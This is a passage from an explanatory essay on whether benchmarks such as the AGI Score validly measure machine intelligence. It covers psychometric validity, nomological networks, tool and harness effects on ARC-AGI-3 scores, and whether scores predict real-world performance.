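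One likely explanation is that a direct question about women or race triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. A low score may show only that the model recognises an offensive statement. The study is limited because it used one task for each kind of prejudice and could include only 16 models in this comparison. Even so, it shows that a test can produce fairly consistent scores that correlate with other tests as theory predicts, without measuring what it is named for.

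Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave four older models from OpenAI and Meta a questionnaire about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy again. The answers generally met the usual standards of validity, though Llama 2's failed one. The newer of the four models did better than the older ones.

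These results don't contradict Jung and colleagues, because Li and colleagues mainly tested whether the models' answers fitted together as human answers do. Their method also encouraged consistency, since each model received its earlier answers before giving the next. The models don't shop on Amazon, so their answers can't describe their own experience. The answers probably reflect what the models have learned about how shoppers talk, which is a real ability but not what a shopper's answers measure.

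This is only indirect evidence about the AGI Score, which depends mostly on tests of ability. Giving the socially acceptable answer can make a model seem fair even if it doesn't act fairly, but it isn't enough to solve an unfamiliar puzzle. Contamination is a more serious threat to ability tests, because the right answers are often public.

### Can a human test still diagnose a weakness?

Hendrycks and colleagues, who designed the AGI Score, can reply that their tests are useful even without measurement invariance. If a system reads a story on Monday and cannot describe the plot on Wednesday, its user knows not to rely on it to remember a meeting, whether it never stored the story or cannot retrieve it. They describe their rubric as a diagnostic tool for finding such weaknesses.

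The reply works well when the test closely resembles the task that matters, but less well when the test stands in for something broader. If a system fails a puzzle in picture form, the developer needs to know whether to improve its reasoning or its vision, and the score alone doesn't show which. Rewriting the puzzle in words can show this, because only the form of the puzzle changes. Researchers can run hundreds of such variations on a machine without tiring it or letting it learn from earlier attempts, which psychologists can't do with people.

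Passing a test is often harder to interpret than failing it. A system that recalls the story has shown that it can recall that story, but anyone who says it "matches a well-educated adult in memory" also assumes that it would remember other things as an adult would. The defence therefore supports using the cognitive profile as a list of faults to investigate, but gives much less support to comparing the system with people by a percentile or total score.

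### A network of predictions

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes using nomological networks to give words like "reasoning" a testable meaning for machines. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, is a description of how a construct relates to other constructs and to observable results. Their test of anxiety gained support from such relations because it correlated with some measures and not with others.

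Freiesleben prefers the network approach to two alternatives because it defines reasoning by its relations to other things, so researchers can begin before anyone has found the mechanism. The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that an attribute exist and cause the test results, which is very hard to establish for "reasoning" inside a language model. With Messick's approach, researchers judge the evidence for each use of a score, but they get less help in saying what reasoning is.

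In this method, designers write down the network before they build any tests. They might predict that reasoning correlates positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence. They then build tests for specific tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and check that two independently designed tests of the same task agree. Next, they combine the tasks into a reasoning score and check whether its correlations across many models match the predictions. If not, the designers revise the tests or the network.

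CHC theory would supply the first version of the network. Freiesleben recognises that the theory describes people, but argues that starting from a human theory keeps "reasoning" close to what readers understand by the word. A theory with g at the top would normally predict at least a weak positive correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence, so designers who adopted g but expected no correlation, as in the example, would have to explain why.

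The last step is the hardest, because when a prediction fails, researchers can't tell whether the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, since AI benchmarks are less developed than human tests. But if machine abilities are organised differently from human ones, as the correlations among model scores suggest they may be, this policy could lead researchers to discard good tests and keep only those that make machines look human.

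To meet this standard, the AGI Score's designers would have to predict which of the ten components should correlate, and how strongly, before grading any more systems. They would also need a second test of each ability and results from dozens of systems that are not closely related. Sühr and colleagues add that the predictions should be risky, so that they would probably fail if the theory were wrong. The prediction that good models will do well on the test is not risky, because model size and training data could produce the same result even if the test didn't measure intelligence.

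### Sound steps that don't connect

Another proposal, *Measurement to Meaning* (Olawale Salaudeen and co-authors, May 2025), starts with the claim someone wants to make and matches it to the measurements and kinds of validity that would support it. Reynolds notes that this framework also allows for one person to measure and another to make the claim. Salaudeen also co-authored the AGI Score.

A rubric that followed this approach would list the claims it permits and the evidence for each. GPT-5, for example, scored 7 out of 10 in reasoning. Accurate grading is enough to show that the model met certain pass marks. Showing that it falls short of an educated adult also requires human results and evidence of measurement invariance. To show that it can settle insurance disputes, researchers would have to test it on insurance disputes.

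In a July 2026 paper, Reynolds uses "projectibility" to mean how well the evidence supports extending a result from observed cases to particular new ones. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each claim in a chain may not be enough to support the conclusion. For example, a model may answer 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant documents. In a separate study, lawyers may catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Both findings can be true even if the tool fails to find an important case in 20% of searches, leaving a fifth of the finished memos defective, because neither study checked for missing cases.

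Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites an independent evaluation which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The databases may have been reliable, but the companies hadn't shown that the tools would accurately report what was in them.

A chain can also break when the studies examine exactly the same systems and cases. Suppose that two systems each write 200 memos and that reviewers catch 90% of all the defective ones:

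| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 20 | 80 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 10 | 80 |
| Defects left, if reviewers caught 90% from each system | 2 | 8 |
| Defects actually left | 10 | 0 |

The high-scoring system makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to spot. An evaluator who applied the average catch rate to both systems would choose the high-scoring one, which is worse for this office. The evaluator needs a separate catch rate for each system.

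Reynolds asks evaluators to record five things about each end of a step: what they tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome, and over what period. For an AGI Score, this record would include the model version, settings and tools, the rule for choosing questions, the scoring method and the dates. A company that wanted to use the score to choose a customer service system would make the same record for its own service and compare the two. It would need separate evidence for each difference, or it could ignore the AGI Score and test the system on its own customers' questions.

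Adding more components to a rubric doesn't remove the need to check that its score means the same for a machine as for a person. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics and coding may be generally capable, or it may only be good at short written tasks that supply all the necessary information. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, but a task that takes weeks and requires the system to find its own information might.

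### A model or a system?

An AI product usually combines a model with other parts, such as a search engine, a file of saved notes, and software that decides what the model sees. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or what access and effort each side has. For a machine, access includes tools such as search and saved notes.

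Hendrycks and colleagues think that tools can make a system look more general than it is. Pasting earlier material into the context window can stand in for long-term memory, but the model has to process that material again each time, which takes a lot of computation. They argue that this won't scale to work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. Search compensates for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training, and also hides its lack of a memory that grows with private experience.

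The opposing view is that a product's built-in tools are part of what it can do, so testing it without them would be like testing a navigation app without its map. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework is closer to this view because it evaluates the whole system.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might instead take the form of an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but even this is hard to separate from a tool. It isn't obvious why storing experience as numbers should count as memory if storing it as written notes does not. If notes are too slow or incomplete, a demanding enough memory test should show this without a ban on tools. A test that lasted three weeks and covered thousands of events would be more convincing than one whose contents could fit on a page of notes.

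Banning external tools, such as saved notes, makes more sense for locating a fault than for judging the finished product. A developer who wants to know whether a model can store new information should switch off its notes, just as a doctor testing someone's eyesight asks them to take off their glasses. But a customer who wants to know whether the product will remember an allergy should test it with the notes on. An evaluator could report both results, and the difference would show how much the system depends on its tools.

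### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and manages the record of earlier turns. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the model's context window.

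ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, which is reasonable because the other companies' models run under the same conditions. Someone who wants to know what OpenAI's complete system can do on these games has a good reason to prefer 99.9%.

Neither figure is clearly the right one to compare with people. Human players bring their own memory to the games, so a harness that manages the model's memory badly might put the model at an unfair disadvantage. But if OpenAI's methods suit these games unusually well, the higher score could overstate how well the system would handle other unfamiliar problems. Running both harnesses on a different set of long tasks would help show which explanation is better.

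The 37-point gap also doesn't mean that the model solved 37% more levels. The score squares the ratio of human actions to the system's own, so a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score (1 ÷ 1.26)², or about 63%. Better memory management could raise that score to nearly 100% just by preventing wasted moves. A model could also score 63% by completing some levels efficiently and failing others, which would be a much more serious weakness.

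If harnesses can make this much difference, an AGI Score should specify the harness used. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its automatic mode, but a different mode, a larger context window or better notes might raise its score. The score could also rise from one year to the next because the surrounding software improved, with no change in the underlying model.

### Do the totals predict anything outside the tests?

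For users, the most practical evidence would be that systems with higher totals do better at work the rubric didn't test. No published study appears to have tested this for the AGI Score, the OECD's levels or either of Google DeepMind's frameworks. Hendrycks and colleagues say their AGI Score doesn't directly predict automation. ADeLe, which uses a set of ratings rather than a total, does predict success on individual questions from new benchmarks, but this doesn't show that it predicts success at work outside benchmarks.

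Caban cites a study by Meimandi and co-authors which found that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them. That finding is about which qualities the evaluations measure, so it doesn't show that a broader rubric would also fail.

Evidence that a test is valid for people doesn't show that it is valid for machines. Passing a bar exam is a useful sign that a person can practise law partly because the person also has abilities and habits that the exam doesn't test. Few human candidates would invent a court case, so examiners have little reason to check for it. A machine could outscore most candidates and still make this error. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

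A direct study would score many systems, then measure how well they do on real tasks that the graders had not seen. The number of systems matters more than the number of tasks. Reynolds points out that a single system's benchmark scores are the same whichever task it attempts, so they can't explain why it succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. Even with 20 independent systems, an observed correlation of 0.5 between scores and results would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8.

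The total should also be compared with simpler predictors. Newer and larger models tend to do better at most things, so a ten-component score could predict success at work but do so no better than a model's release date or its result on one good benchmark. If the total predicted better than these, it would be useful even without measurement invariance between people and machines. If the profile of component scores predicted better still, for example by showing that weak memory storage leads to failure on long projects, that would be evidence that the separate components matter.
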